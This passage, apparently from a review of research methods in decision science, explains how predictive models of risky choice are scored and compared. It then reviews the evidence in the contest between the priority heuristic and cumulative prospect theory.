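Lower scores are better on all three measures. A model that always gives each of two options a probability of 0.5 has a prediction error of 0.5, a log-loss of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.25. The next table shows the scores of a utility model and a heuristic on four held-out choices.

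| | Utility model | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| *p* for choice 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| *p* for choice 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| *p* for choice 3 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| *p* for choice 4 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Prediction error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Log-loss | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Brier score | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Both models mispredict only the fourth choice, but the heuristic is more confident in its wrong prediction. That choice adds 1.90 to the heuristic's total log-loss and 0.92 to the utility model's. Raising the heuristic's error rate from 15% to 25%, the best constant rate for these choices, improves its scores to 0.56 and 0.19, which are still worse than the utility model's. If the utility model also had a constant error rate of 15%, its scores would be identical to the heuristic's original scores. The difference in scores therefore comes entirely from the choice rule, which a report of log-loss alone would not show.

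Prediction error may be all that matters to someone who has to act on a single forecast, such as a shop deciding which of two phones to stock. Anyone who needs the probabilities themselves should use log-loss or the Brier score. Under both, a forecaster who believes an option has a 70% chance of being chosen gets the best expected score by giving it 70%. One confident mistake can dominate the log-loss, and giving the chosen option a probability of zero makes it infinite, but a single choice can add at most 1 to the total Brier score.

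The scores often agree in practice. He and colleagues ranked their models under all three scores and found rank correlations above 0.94 for gambles with only gains. The correlations were lower, but still above 0.75, for gambles that mixed gains and losses, so the choice of score could matter more there.

### Information criteria, Bayes factors and new kinds of problem

Cross-validation can be slow, and it leaves less data for fitting. An information criterion uses all the data to fit the model and then adds a penalty for its parameters. The best known is the Akaike information criterion:

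AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of free parameters and ln *L* is the log-likelihood of the best fit. A lower AIC is better. Suppose a person answers 60 questions, and CPT with six free parameters reaches a log-likelihood of −30, while a heuristic whose only free parameter is an error rate reaches −34. CPT fits better, but its AIC is 72 and the heuristic's is 70. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the 2 in front of *k* with the natural logarithm of the number of choices, about 4.1 here, so the heuristic's advantage grows, with a BIC of 72 compared with 85 for CPT.

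Both criteria are misleading when the number of parameters is a poor guide to a model's flexibility. For example, *k* is too low for a heuristic if the researcher fits the order of reasons to the data but doesn't count it as a parameter. The AIC penalty is accurate only when there are many choices per parameter. With ten, as for CPT in this example, it is somewhat too small.

A Bayes factor compares the probability of the data under two models before fitting. To calculate it, a researcher must state in advance how plausible each parameter value is (the prior), then average the probability of the data over all those values, weighted by the prior. If a model's prior covers many values that predict the data poorly, the average is low, so the Bayes factor automatically penalises flexibility.

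Suppose a person's choices agree with a heuristic in eight questions out of ten. If the heuristic fixes the rate of agreement at 85%, the probability of this result is 0.276. A version with a free rate fits better, because its best value, 80%, gives a probability of 0.302. But if the researcher treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the probability averaged over those rates is 0.091, and the Bayes factor is about 3 to 1 in favour of the fixed rate. If the researcher allowed only rates from 70% to 90%, the average would be 0.272 and the data would hardly favour either version. The prior is therefore part of the model, and a very wide prior for the parameters of CPT can make the comparison favour a heuristic even when CPT with ordinary parameter values predicts well.

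In cross-validation, the test data come from the same study as the training data, so a model can succeed by learning regularities that hold only in that study. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) fitted models to some groups of participants and tested them on others. It compared CPT and expected utility with two flexible machine-learning methods that contain no theory of choice. When training and test data came from the same group, the flexible methods did slightly better in most groups. When the data came from different groups, CPT predicted more reliably than one of the flexible methods, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Andrews and colleagues divided each model's error by the lowest error that any of their methods reached when fitted directly to the new group, so a ratio of 1 is about as good as possible.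 The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for CPT and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest.

This was mainly because the gambles were new. When Andrews and colleagues looked only at groups that had faced the same gambles, all the methods transferred about equally well. A test on new people with the same gambles might therefore have missed the weakness of the flexible methods. Transfer tests can mislead too, because a single new study may be unusual or may contain choices that a model was never meant to cover. It is safer to test on several studies and to state beforehand which choices each model is meant to cover.

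### The best score any model could reach

An error rate of 25% is poor if people always give the same answer to the same question, but excellent if they often change their answers. Repeating the choices shows how often they change. Suppose a person chooses option A with the same probability *q* on two occasions, independently. The chance of a switch is then 2*q*(1 − *q*), and the lowest expected Brier score any model can achieve is half that, *q*(1 − *q*).

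If people change their answer to a repeated question 20% of the time, about the middle of the range that Stott found, the lowest possible Brier score is 0.10. The lowest possible prediction error is about 11% if all questions are equally hard, and 20% if every change comes from questions on which the person has no preference. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will seem more predictable than they are, so researchers usually leave time between repetitions or mix the repeated questions with new ones.

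Sifar and Srivastava (2022), in *Over-precise Predictions Cannot Identify Good Choice Models*, applied this idea to the shares of people choosing an option. They gave 58 people 60 choices between a risky and a safe option over three weeks, and each person saw half of the problems twice, at least a week apart. The shares choosing the risky option the first and second time correlated at about 0.85. Sifar and Srivastava then fitted two models from an earlier prediction tournament to one session and used them to predict the other. The winning model's correlation fell by about 10%, and its mean squared error more than doubled. Neither model predicted the second session better than people's own earlier answers did.

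Sifar and Srivastava treat 0.85 as a benchmark for a perfect model, which is slightly too strict because the earlier answers contain noise and a perfect model's predictions would not. If both sessions measure the same stable shares with equal noise, a model that predicted those shares exactly would have a correlation of about 0.92 (the square root of 0.85) with either session. A score of 0.88 on new data is therefore possible, but a score of 0.97 probably indicates a flaw in the test.

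Fudenberg and colleagues turned the best attainable score into a measure they call completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest attainable error)

Fudenberg and colleagues score a model 0 if it does no better than a simple baseline and 1 if it captures everything predictable. Their data contained 8,906 certainty equivalents from 179 students, who had each valued the same 50 gambles. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the smallest sure amount that a person would accept in its place. To estimate the lowest attainable error, they built a lookup table that predicts, for each gamble, the average answer in the training data.

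| Model | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value (the baseline) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| CPT | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

The lookup table hardly improves on CPT, so most of CPT's apparently large error comes from disagreement between people, which no model can predict from the gamble alone. A model that also used each person's other answers could have a lower error than the table. The best model tested of how people invent sequences of coin tosses reached only 24%, so a better theory could still improve predictions of these sequences without new information about people.

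The table needs many answers to each problem and cannot predict answers to a problem that isn't in it. Completeness also depends on the baseline. Einsiedler used the gambles with gains from the same experiment and took the midpoint between a gamble's two prizes as the baseline. Expected utility is 62% complete against that baseline, but the same errors make it about 24% complete if the baseline is expected value.

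The measure also works for choices between two options. If the Brier scores from the four-choice example stayed the same over many choices, and people switched 20% of the time, the utility model would be about 72% complete and the heuristic 35%, with coin-flipping as the baseline.

### How much a theory rules out

High completeness is less impressive if a model could have matched almost any behaviour. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measured this flexibility by fitting CPT to 100 randomly generated sets of certainty equivalents for 25 gambles. They required only that each value lie between the gamble's two prizes and that a plainly better gamble never have a lower value than a worse one. For each set, they divided CPT's error by the error of expected value. The average ratio is the model's restrictiveness, which is 0 for a model that can match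 everything and 1 for a model that does no better than expected value.

CPT's restrictiveness was 0.29, meaning it was 71% complete on random data. On real data it was 95% complete. It captures something about people, but much of its success comes from flexibility. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang also tested versions with fewer parameters. They used a weighting function with two parameters, one for its curvature and one for its height.

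| Free parameters of CPT | Completeness on real data | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Value curvature and both weighting parameters | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Both weighting parameters | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Value curvature and weighting curvature | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Value curvature only | 0.18 | 0.81 |

AIC would penalise the two versions with two free parameters equally. Yet the one that keeps both weighting parameters predicts real data better and matches random data less well, so it is better on both counts. Adding value curvature to it raises completeness by four points and lowers restrictiveness by twenty. These figures depend on how the researcher generates the random data. Small changes to that procedure moved CPT's restrictiveness between 0.17 and 0.41. On gambles with three outcomes it was 0.50, so gambles with two outcomes are an easy test of CPT.

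This measure is still useful alongside cross-validation, because cross-validation tends to favour the more flexible model when there is enough data. Cross-validation shows which model predicts best after fitting, but a reader may also want to know how much a theory predicted before anyone fitted it to the people being studied.

Einsiedler measured this by drawing 1,000 sets of parameter values from distributions based on published estimates and averaging the resulting errors. CPT was 97% complete when fitted to the experiment and 64% complete with values drawn from the literature. Expected utility fell only from 62% to 52%. Expected value, which has no parameters to fit, reached 49%. CPT did worse than the midpoint guess when its values were drawn evenly from the whole permitted range. About a third of CPT's success in this experiment therefore came from fitting, and most of the rest came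 from what earlier studies had found about its parameters. This suggests that it would be useful for any comparison with a parameter-free heuristic to include CPT with published values as well as CPT with fitted ones.

An older measure, proposed by the economist Reinhard Selten in 1991, subtracts a theory's area from its hit rate. The hit rate is the share of people whose choices the theory allows. The area is the share of all possible patterns of choice that the theory allows. Ten questions with two options each have 1,024 possible patterns of answers. A rule with no free parameters, no ties and no allowance for error allows only one of them, so its area is about 0.001. A theory that allows every pattern has a hit rate of 1 and an area of 1, so its score is 0.

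*Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) reports a real example of this from an experiment in which people chose between knitted ponchos. The choices of 167 people did not fit any single ranking of the ponchos. A limited-attention model, in which people pick their favourite among the options they notice, accounted for all 167. But it also accounted for all 10,000 simulated people who chose at random, so its score was zero.

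In a similar experiment with dresses, the same limited-attention model accounted for 91% of such people and 37% of random choosers, for a score of 0.55 on Selten's difference. A shortlisting model, in which people discard options on one criterion and then choose on another, accounted for only 5% of people and 0.8% of random choosers, for a score of 0.04. But shortlisting scores higher, 6.3 to 2.5, if the hit rate is divided by the area. The ratio gives a high score to a theory that describes few people but would rarely do so by luck. The difference gives more credit for describing many people, so a comparison that has to cover a whole population should normally use it.

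Selten's measure suits theories that rule out some patterns outright. Einsiedler explains that it fails for models that predict amounts of money, because a formula with a few parameters exactly matches a vanishingly small share of all possible answers. Every such model therefore has an area of zero, however flexible it is. Adding a choice rule that gives every option some probability causes the opposite problem, because the model then rules out nothing and its area is 1.

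### Pooling information across people

A researcher who fits CPT separately to each person must estimate six or seven parameters from perhaps a hundred choices. Some estimates will be extreme by chance. Hierarchical estimation reduces this problem by assuming that people's parameters come from a common distribution, which the researcher estimates together with the individual values. Each person's estimate then moves towards the group average, and it moves further when that person's choices contain less information. This movement is called shrinkage.

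In a simple case with normal distributions, the weight on a person's own estimate is the variance between people divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error of the estimate. Suppose that α has a mean of 0.8 in a group and a standard deviation of 0.1 between people. One person's choices alone give an estimate of 0.4, with a standard error of 0.2. The weight on that estimate is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2, so the pooled estimate is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the person had answered many more questions and the standard error were 0.05, the weight would be 0.8 and the pooled estimate 0.48.

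Pooling reduces variance but adds some bias for unusual people, so it should help most when a model has many parameters and each person makes few choices. The evidence is mixed. *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models of choice* (Scheibehenne and Pachur, 2014) compared fitting with and without pooling on 64 people who each answered 138 problems in two sessions a week apart. The models were a version of CPT with seven free parameters and a rival with four. Pooling brought each person's parameter values in the two sessions closer together and improved predictions as measured by likelihood. But it did not improve the correlation between people's parameters in the two sessions, and it did not do better on every measure of predictive accuracy.

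Scheibehenne and Pachur attribute this to strong correlations between parameters within each model, such as that between α and ρ. A person's choices therefore provide little information about either parameter alone, so the method pulls both estimates strongly towards the group average, reducing individual differences as well as noise. A researcher who wants to relate one person's α to their age or income should therefore check the result against separate estimates.

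Pooling parameter estimates across people can improve the predictions of cumulative prospect theory (CPT) without adding any data. For a fair comparison, the researcher should also pool the heuristic's error rates and any free thresholds. For an entirely new person, there are no individual choices to fit, so both models must predict from the group's distribution of parameters.

### Common errors and how they show

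Most errors in these tests leave a trace that a researcher or reviewer can look for.

- The same problem appears in both training and test data. Copies are easy to miss when one version lists the gambles in the opposite order or doubles every amount. A flexible model can then score well by memory. To check, put all versions of a problem in the same part and run the test again. A sharp fall in the flexible model's score reveals the leak. In Scheibehenne and Pachur's data, 38 of the 138 problems occurred in both sessions, so a test of prediction across sessions should also report the other 100 separately.
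- A study claims to predict new people but trains on other choices by the same people. The score falls when the researcher holds out whole people instead.
- The researcher picks the formula, threshold or choice rule that gives the best test score. The test data have then become training data. The winning version does worse on a fresh sample, and its lead shrinks more than that of models with fewer versions to choose from. A third set of data, which nobody uses until the end, prevents this.
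- The fitting program stops before it finds the best parameters. CPT contains expected utility as a special case, so it can never fit the training data worse under the same choice rule. If it does, the program has failed. He and colleagues ran theirs from 500 starting points for this reason.
- A few impossible predictions dominate the log-loss. The model then looks terrible on log-loss and respectable on the Brier score. Researchers can set a minimum probability, such as 0.01, but should do so before seeing the results and apply it to every model.
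- Someone has swapped the labels of the options. A model whose prediction error is well above 50% is usually a good model with its predictions reversed.
- The analysis treats 100 choices from each of 50 people as 5,000 independent observations. The standard errors look very small, and they grow when the researcher resamples whole people, as Einsiedler did, instead of single choices.

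## The priority heuristic against prospect theory

When Brandstätter and colleagues introduced the priority heuristic in 2006, they reported that it predicted people's choices better than CPT. Within four years, critics had published several tests in which it did little better than guessing, or worse. Most of the disagreement arose because the two sides used different problems, had the models predict different things, and took CPT's parameters from different sources.

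### The four contests of 2006

Brandstätter and colleagues tested the heuristic against CPT and two other optimisation models on 260 problems from four published studies, none of which aimed to test the heuristic. A model scored a point for each problem where it predicted the option that most participants had chosen. Security-potential/aspiration theory combines a weighted value similar to CPT's with the chance of reaching a target amount, and has six free parameters. The transfer-of-attention-exchange model (TAX), from the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, averages a gamble's outcomes after shifting weight from the better to the worse ones, and has three free parameters.

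To avoid overfitting, Brandstätter and colleagues took the models' parameter values from other studies. Their three sets of values for CPT differ widely. The exponent for gains, for example, is 0.88, 0.55 or 0.33, depending on the set. The table shows CPT's average score with the values from other studies, the range across the three sets, and its score when fitted to the contest problems themselves.

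| Source of the problems | Problems | Priority heuristic | CPT, borrowed values | CPT, fitted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky, 1979: simple gambles | 14 | 100% | 64% (50–71%) | none available |
| Lopes and Oden, 1999: gambles with five outcomes | 90 | 87% | 73% (67–87%) | 87% |
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1992: gambles against sure amounts | 56 | 89% | 79% (75–80%) | 91% |
| Erev and colleagues, 2002: random gambles | 100 | 85% | 82% (75–89%) | 99% |

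In the third contest, Brandstätter and colleagues inferred the choices from certainty equivalents. For example, one gamble offered a 90% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of $50. Participants valued it at $83, less than its expected value of $95, so the researchers counted this as a preference for a sure $95 over the gamble.

Over all 260 problems, the heuristic predicted 87% of the majority choices and CPT 77%. Security-potential/aspiration theory predicted 79% and TAX 69%, but each of these two scores leaves out the set of problems used to estimate that theory's parameters. The omissions make little difference to the ranking, because the heuristic also predicted about 87% of the majority choices on the problems that each theory was tested on. The heuristic beat older simple rules by much more; minimax, for instance, predicted 49%.

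CPT scores 12 to 17 points higher with fitted parameters than it does on average with parameters borrowed from earlier studies. With fitted parameters, it would have tied with the heuristic in one contest and won two. Those scores are not predictions, so Brandstätter and colleagues were right to leave them out of the ranking. But the average for the borrowed parameters combines good and bad sets. One set, which covered only gains, tied with the heuristic on the five-outcome gambles, and another beat the heuristic by 89% to 85% on the random gambles. If CPT had used the best borrowed set in each contest, and the tie had extended to losses, its overall score would have been about 85%. Nobody could have known in advance which set to use, so this is not a fair prediction either, but it shows that much of the ten-point gap depended on which earlier study supplied the parameters.

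Many of the problems also did little to distinguish the models. If one model is right on 85 of 100 random problems and another on 89, both must be right on at least 74, so their predictions can differ on at most 26.

### The limits of the heuristic

Brandstätter and colleagues set their limit on expected values after testing the rule on 450 problems from a study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues. Every gamble in that study had a minimum of zero, so the heuristic's first reason never settled the choice. They divided the problems into four groups by the ratio of the larger expected value to the smaller, with average ratios of 1.0, 1.8, 2.6 and 5.8.

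In the group with nearly equal expected values, the heuristic beat every optimisation model by 16 to 40 percentage points, and it still led in the next group. The optimisation models did better once one expected value was more than about twice the other. In the group with the largest ratios, the heuristic was right only slightly more than half the time, and expected value did about as well as the best optimisation model. Brandstätter and colleagues concluded that a model doesn't need to transform amounts or probabilities to predict the easy choices either.

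They also exclude pairs in which one gamble dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good in every respect. Hilbig (2008), in *One-reason decision making in risky choice?*, cites an objection by Marc Oliver Rieger and Mei Wang that any heuristic should handle such cases smoothly. Given a 50% and a 45% chance of winning £100, for example, almost anyone would take the 50% chance. The heuristic predicts a guess, because the minimum gains are equal, their probabilities differ by only 5 points and the maximum gains are equal. Hilbig also cites a simulation by Birnbaum in which the two exclusions together removed more than half of all randomly generated pairs.

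Although a model may reasonably cover only some choices, the 87% describes the heuristic's performance on problems that mostly suit it. Three of the four contests used gambles with equal or similar expected values, and the heuristic scored lowest in the fourth, where expected values varied freely.

### Problems that separate the models

Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Do People Make Decisions Under Risk Based on Ignorance?*, ran three studies with problems chosen because the priority heuristic and cumulative prospect theory (CPT) predict different choices. The heuristic was very accurate when it agreed with CPT but very inaccurate when it did not. They suggested that the heuristic might have done well in earlier tests because the problems could not distinguish it from CPT.

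Hilbig varied the agreement more finely. Consider a choice between these gambles:

- 4,000 with probability 0.4, otherwise 1,200
- 3,150 with probability 0.5, otherwise 950

The minimum gains differ by too little to settle the choice, so the heuristic predicts that people will compare the probabilities next and choose the second gamble. But the first gamble has the higher minimum, maximum and expected value (2,320 against 2,050). If people base their choice on one reason and ignore the rest, these advantages should make no difference.

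Hilbig gave 41 people 36 problems, all within the heuristic's limits. The problems fell into four equal groups, with zero, one, two or three other reasons supporting the heuristic's prediction.

| Other reasons supporting the prediction | Choices that matched the heuristic | Choices that matched the best order for each person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 27% |
| One | 39% | 60% |
| Two | 96% | 94% |
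| Three | 96% | 96% |

The heuristic matched 63% of choices on average, but this figure overstates the support for it. When no other model made the same prediction, four out of five choices went against the heuristic.

A defender of the heuristic could answer that everyone decides by one reason but that people differ in which reason they consider first. Such a group would also match the published heuristic more often when more reasons agreed. Hilbig therefore tried all six orders for each person and kept the one that fitted best. The published order fitted best for only one of the 41 people, and an order that starts with probabilities fitted best for 19. The match still rose steeply as more reasons agreed (last column of the table). However, Hilbig kept the thresholds fixed, and the problems no longer divided evenly into quarters once the order varied between people.

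In *How to study cognitive decision algorithms*, Fiedler (2010) varied information that, according to the priority heuristic, people ignore. Fifty students each chose between a risky and a safer gamble in 32 problems. The worst outcomes of the two gambles differed by either a seventh or a fourteenth of the largest possible gain. A seventh exceeds the one-tenth threshold, so the heuristic predicts that everyone will disregard the probabilities and take the safer gamble. A fourteenth is below the threshold, and Fiedler built the problems so that the later steps would then favour the risky gamble. The better outcome was either 5 or 40 percentage points more likely in the risky gamble than in the safer one. The next table shows how often the students chose the risky gamble.

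| Difference between worst outcomes | Heuristic's prediction | Chances differ by 5 points | Chances differ by 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seventh of the largest gain | 0% | 61% | 88% |
| A fourteenth of the largest gain | 100% | 72% | 88% |

The difference between the worst outcomes had some effect when the probabilities were close and none when they were far apart. The probabilities mattered most in the problems where the heuristic predicts that nobody considers them. In one such problem, students chose between a gamble that paid 126 with probability 78% and 82 otherwise, and another that paid 103 with probability 38% and 100 otherwise. The heuristic predicts that they will choose the second because its minimum is higher, but 96% chose the first. The expected values were close, at about 116 and 101.

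The heuristic matched 52.6% of choices overall, and 52.9% in the 26 of Fiedler's 64 problems where the ratio of expected values was at most 1.2. The students' choices agreed with one another much more than random choices would, so carelessness does not explain the result. Fiedler did not test CPT on these problems, so the study gives no reason to prefer it.

### The reply from the heuristic's authors

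In *Risky choice with heuristics*, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2008) answered the early critics, including Birnbaum, Rieger and Wang, and Johnson. Johnson's objection, in *Process Models Deserve Process Data* (2008), concerned how people look up information. Brandstätter and colleagues mainly argued that people have an "adaptive toolbox" of several heuristics and use the priority heuristic only for some problems. A wrong prediction might therefore mean that the problem had prompted people to use a different rule.

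In a *Postscript* to the reply, Brandstätter and colleagues proposed that people first look for a solution without conflict, in which one gamble has a clear advantage and the other has none. Only if they find no such solution do they turn to the priority heuristic. Birnbaum had shown that CPT and TAX do at least as well as the heuristic when each model gets its best-fitting parameters. Brandstätter and colleagues objected that fitting free parameters is an inadequate test.

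This last objection is sound, but it does not apply to Hilbig's or Fiedler's results, which involve no fitted version of CPT. The weakness of the toolbox defence is that researchers can explain any failure by proposing another rule, unless they state in advance which rule applies where. In *New tests of cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic* (2008), Birnbaum traces how the exceptions accumulated. Brandstätter and colleagues repeated part of an earlier study by Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete, and their heuristic again predicted fewer than half of the majority choices. They then suggested that people use another rule when two outcomes of a gamble are equally likely, as they were in some of those problems.

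Brandstätter and colleagues accept that they need to specify when people use each heuristic, and call this "the task ahead". They add that optimisation models have a similar problem, because their supporters rarely say which parameter values apply in which situation. The 2006 contests support their point, since CPT's score within a single contest varied by up to 21 points depending on the choice of borrowed values.

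### Birnbaum's tests of both models

Birnbaum designed new problems to avoid the exceptions in the reply. In each, neither gamble dominated the other, no outcome appeared in both gambles with the same probability, and the expected values were fairly close. Two of the questions were these:

| | Risky gamble | Safer gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 60% chance of $92, 10% of $90, 30% of $7 | 80% chance of $66, 10% of $8, 10% of $7 |
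| Question 2 | 70% chance of $92, 20% of $8, 10% of $7 | 70% chance of $66, 10% of $63, 20% of $7 |

The risky gamble is better in question 2 than in question 1, because a 10% chance of $90 has become $92 and a 20% chance of $7 has become $8. The safer gamble is worse, because a 10% chance of $66 has become $63 and a 10% chance of $8 has become $7. So anyone who prefers the risky gamble in question 1 should also prefer it in question 2. CPT implies this whatever its parameters, since it never values a dominated gamble more highly than the one that dominates it. The priority heuristic also rules out a switch from risky to safer. It predicts a switch from safer to risky, because the minimum gain is $7 in every gamble and it therefore chooses the gamble less likely to pay the minimum, which is the safer one in question 1 and the risky one in question 2.

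TAX can predict the switch that the other two cannot. It gives each listed outcome a weight that depends on its probability *p*, usually *p*<sup>0.7</sup>, and then moves part of that weight from better outcomes to worse ones. In an even chance of $100 or nothing, the worse outcome ends up with two-thirds of the weight, and the gamble is worth about $33. Because of the power of 0.7, two outcomes with a 5% chance each have more weight together than one with a 10% chance. Splitting a good outcome into two nearly equal ones therefore makes a gamble more attractive, and splitting a bad outcome makes it less attractive.

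| Value in dollars | Risky, question 1 | Safer, question 1 | Risky, question 2 | Safer, question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPT, 1992 estimates | 50.9 | 42.7 | 51.2 | 42.3 |
| TAX, usual values | 49.6 | 27.4 | 32.8 | 39.4 |

Birnbaum gave the questions to 167 students twice, about ten minutes apart, and used the changes in their answers to separate errors from preferences. An estimated 62% truly preferred the risky gamble in question 1 and the safer one in question 2, while only 5% had the preferences the heuristic predicts. Three similar pairs of questions showed the same pattern more weakly. The heuristic correctly predicted the majority choice in one of the eight questions.

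The ratio of expected values in these questions ran from about 1.03 to 1.31. The heuristic failed even on the two questions with ratios below 1.1, not only at ratios like 1.3, where a defender might say the choice is too easy for it.

A further test applies to every rule that compares gambles on one reason at a time, whatever the order of the reasons or the thresholds. Under such a rule, if a feature is the same in both gambles, changing it by the same amount in both should not reverse a preference. Birnbaum (2010) calls this property interactive independence. In the 2008 experiment, students chose between a risky gamble that paid $100 or $5 and a safer one that paid $50 or $20. The chance of the higher prize was the same in both gambles, and Birnbaum varied it from question to question. In a second series of questions, the safer gamble's higher prize was $70 instead of $50.

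| Chance of the higher prize | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred $50 or $20 | 24% | 41% | 66% | 83% | 87% |
| Preferred $70 or $20 | 29% | 59% | 70% | 85% | 84% |

The heuristic predicts the safer gamble every time, because the minimum gains differ by $15, more than its $10 threshold. Most people switched as the chance changed, which CPT and TAX both predict. With $50 and a 90% chance, the ratio of expected values is about 1.9, close to the heuristic's limit. With $70, the ratio is about 1.4, and most people still took the risky gamble.

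CPT passed that test but fails others. Birnbaum (2018), in *Behavioral Models of Decision Making Under Risk*, reports that about 70% of students chose the second of these gambles:

- 90% chance of $96, 5% of $14, 5% of $12
- 85% chance of $96, 5% of $90, 10% of $12

The first gamble dominates the second, which differs from it only in lowering a 5% chance of $96 to $90 and a 5% chance of $14 to $12. Most people chose the second, and CPT cannot predict that choice with any parameters. TAX can, since it values the first gamble at about $46 and the second at about $63. The priority heuristic also fails, because its fourth reason, the probability of the maximum, favours the first gamble. But the heuristic was proposed only for choices in which neither gamble dominates, so the result counts more heavily against CPT.

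People's choices between the same gambles can change when the outcomes are listed differently. Brandstätter and colleagues describe an example from Birnbaum's earlier work. People chose between two urns of 100 marbles, one with 85 marbles worth $100 and 15 worth $50, and the other with 95 worth $100 and 5 worth $7. The second urn was chosen by 20%. When Birnbaum listed the first urn's 15 $50 marbles as groups of 10 and 5, and the second urn's 95 $100 marbles as groups of 85 and 10, that share rose to 63%, a change that neither CPT nor the priority heuristic can explain.

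The heuristic has one apparent success that CPT cannot match. Brandstätter and colleagues found that it predicted nine of the ten majority choices in Tversky's 1969 data on circular preferences, including the circle itself. But Tversky had selected the participants, and when Birnbaum and Roman Gutierrez ran new tests with gambles of this kind, the heuristic predicted only 30% of the majority choices.

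Birnbaum chose many of these problems because TAX predicted something unusual there, so its success on them is a poor guide to how well it predicts other choices. TAX came last of the four main models in 2006. The results against CPT and the priority heuristic do not have this weakness, because a model that rules out a pattern of choice many people show is wrong about that pattern, however rarely such problems come up. Such a model can still predict well on average. Fudenberg and colleagues found CPT 95% complete for two-outcome gambles, but those gambles cannot reveal the effects of splitting outcomes.

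### What the design decisions did to the ranking

The heuristic's lead in 2006 was larger for predicting majority choices than it would have been for predicting individual choices. Suppose that 66% of people choose the more popular option in every problem. A model that identifies the popular option in 87% of problems is then right about 62% of individual choices, and one that does so in 77% of problems is right about 59%, so a ten-point lead shrinks to three. No model that makes the same prediction for everyone could exceed 66%, so doing better requires information about the person.

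In *Cognitive models of risky choice*, Glöckner and Pachur (2012) fitted cumulative prospect theory (CPT) to each person's choices in one session and tested how well it predicted that person's choices a week later. All the parameters correlated across the two sessions, most clearly in a simple version of CPT. With personal parameters, CPT predicted individual choices better than expected value, several heuristics and a version of CPT with the same fixed values for everyone. Because the fixed version also predicted less well, CPT's formulas alone cannot explain the advantage. The personal parameters captured something stable about each person.

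The heuristics in that comparison had no adjustable parameters, so they could not be fitted to individuals. Allowing the order of reasons to vary between people might narrow the gap, although Hilbig's results suggest that this would not close it on problems where the reasons conflict. A forecaster who has a customer's earlier choices has good reason to fit CPT to those choices. For a new customer, the forecaster has to use parameter values estimated from other people's choices, as was done in 2006.

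The choice of problems could change the heuristic's score more than either of these decisions. Hilbig's participants followed it in 29% of choices when at most one other reason agreed with it and in 96% when at least two did. At those rates, they would have followed it in 89% of choices if 90% of the problems had been of the second kind, but in only 36% if 10% had been. Hilbig, Fiedler and Birnbaum's 2008 experiment used only gambles with gains, so their results also do not show whether CPT or the heuristic would better predict choices about losses, such as whether to insure a phone.

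## Large comparisons of models of risky choice

The choice problems used by Hilbig, Fiedler and Birnbaum exposed failures in the priority heuristic, but tests of one heuristic cannot show whether heuristics in general predict badly or which optimisation model predicts best. Researchers have since compared dozens of models, and their results also conflict. In one comparison, versions of CPT were among the best of 58 models. In two open prediction competitions, CPT's prediction error was about twice that of BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a model in which people combine expected values with small mental samples of outcomes.

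### Fifty-eight models fitted person by person

He and his colleagues collected models from review articles, journals and a mailing list of decision researchers, and wrote code for each one. They gathered 19 data sets in which 825 people had made 76,910 choices, each between two gambles. No gamble had more than two outcomes, and every person had answered at least 50 problems. They fitted each model to each person's choices separately, using tenfold cross-validation.

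On gambles with only gains, the dual-systems model had the lowest error, about 16%. In this model, an emotional and a deliberate evaluation of each gamble jointly determine the choice. On gambles that mixed gains and losses, two versions of CPT had the lowest error, about 29%. They differ from the 1992 version in their weighting functions.

He and colleagues also grouped the models by the psychological mechanisms they contain. Two mechanisms made the largest difference.

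| Average prediction error of models that | Gains only | Gains and losses |
|---|---|---|
| transform amounts of money | 17% | 32% |
| leave amounts unchanged | 34% | 38% |
| transform probabilities | 21% | 33% |
| leave probabilities unchanged | 30% | 37% |

The first row is nearly as good as the best single model for gains. Once a model allowed the value of money to be nonlinear, its other features made little difference for these problems.

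The averages exaggerate the curve's effect, because the models that leave amounts unchanged include nearly all the heuristics, which differ from the rest in many other ways. Pairs of models that differ only in the curve are better evidence. Expected utility predicted better than expected value, and regret theory, in which people anticipate how they will feel about the option they turned down, predicted better with a curved value function than with a straight one. So the curve helps, but these pairs do not show that it accounts for the whole gap between 17% and 34%.

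### Where the heuristics ranked

Most of the heuristics ranked in the lower part of the table. Models that compare ranks or apply thresholds, as many heuristics do, did worse on average than models without these features. The exception was the economist Jonathan Leland's similarity model, which beat every other heuristic. In this model, a person ignores small differences between amounts or between probabilities and decides on what remains. It is also the only heuristic in the comparison that transforms amounts of money, and He and colleagues cite its lead as further evidence for that mechanism. The transformation can be adjusted to fit each person, unlike a rule with fixed steps, so the model's success only weakly supports the idea that people do well to ignore information.

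The crude error rule that He and colleagues gave the heuristics explains little of their low rank, because prediction error counts only which option a model favours. The choice problems may explain more. Of the 343 people in the data sets with only gains, 256 came from two studies by the psychologist Neil Stewart and colleagues, in which each gamble paid one prize or nothing. When neither prize is certain, both gambles have a minimum gain of zero, so minimax can only guess, the priority heuristic skips its first reason, and equiprobable always chooses the gamble with the larger prize.

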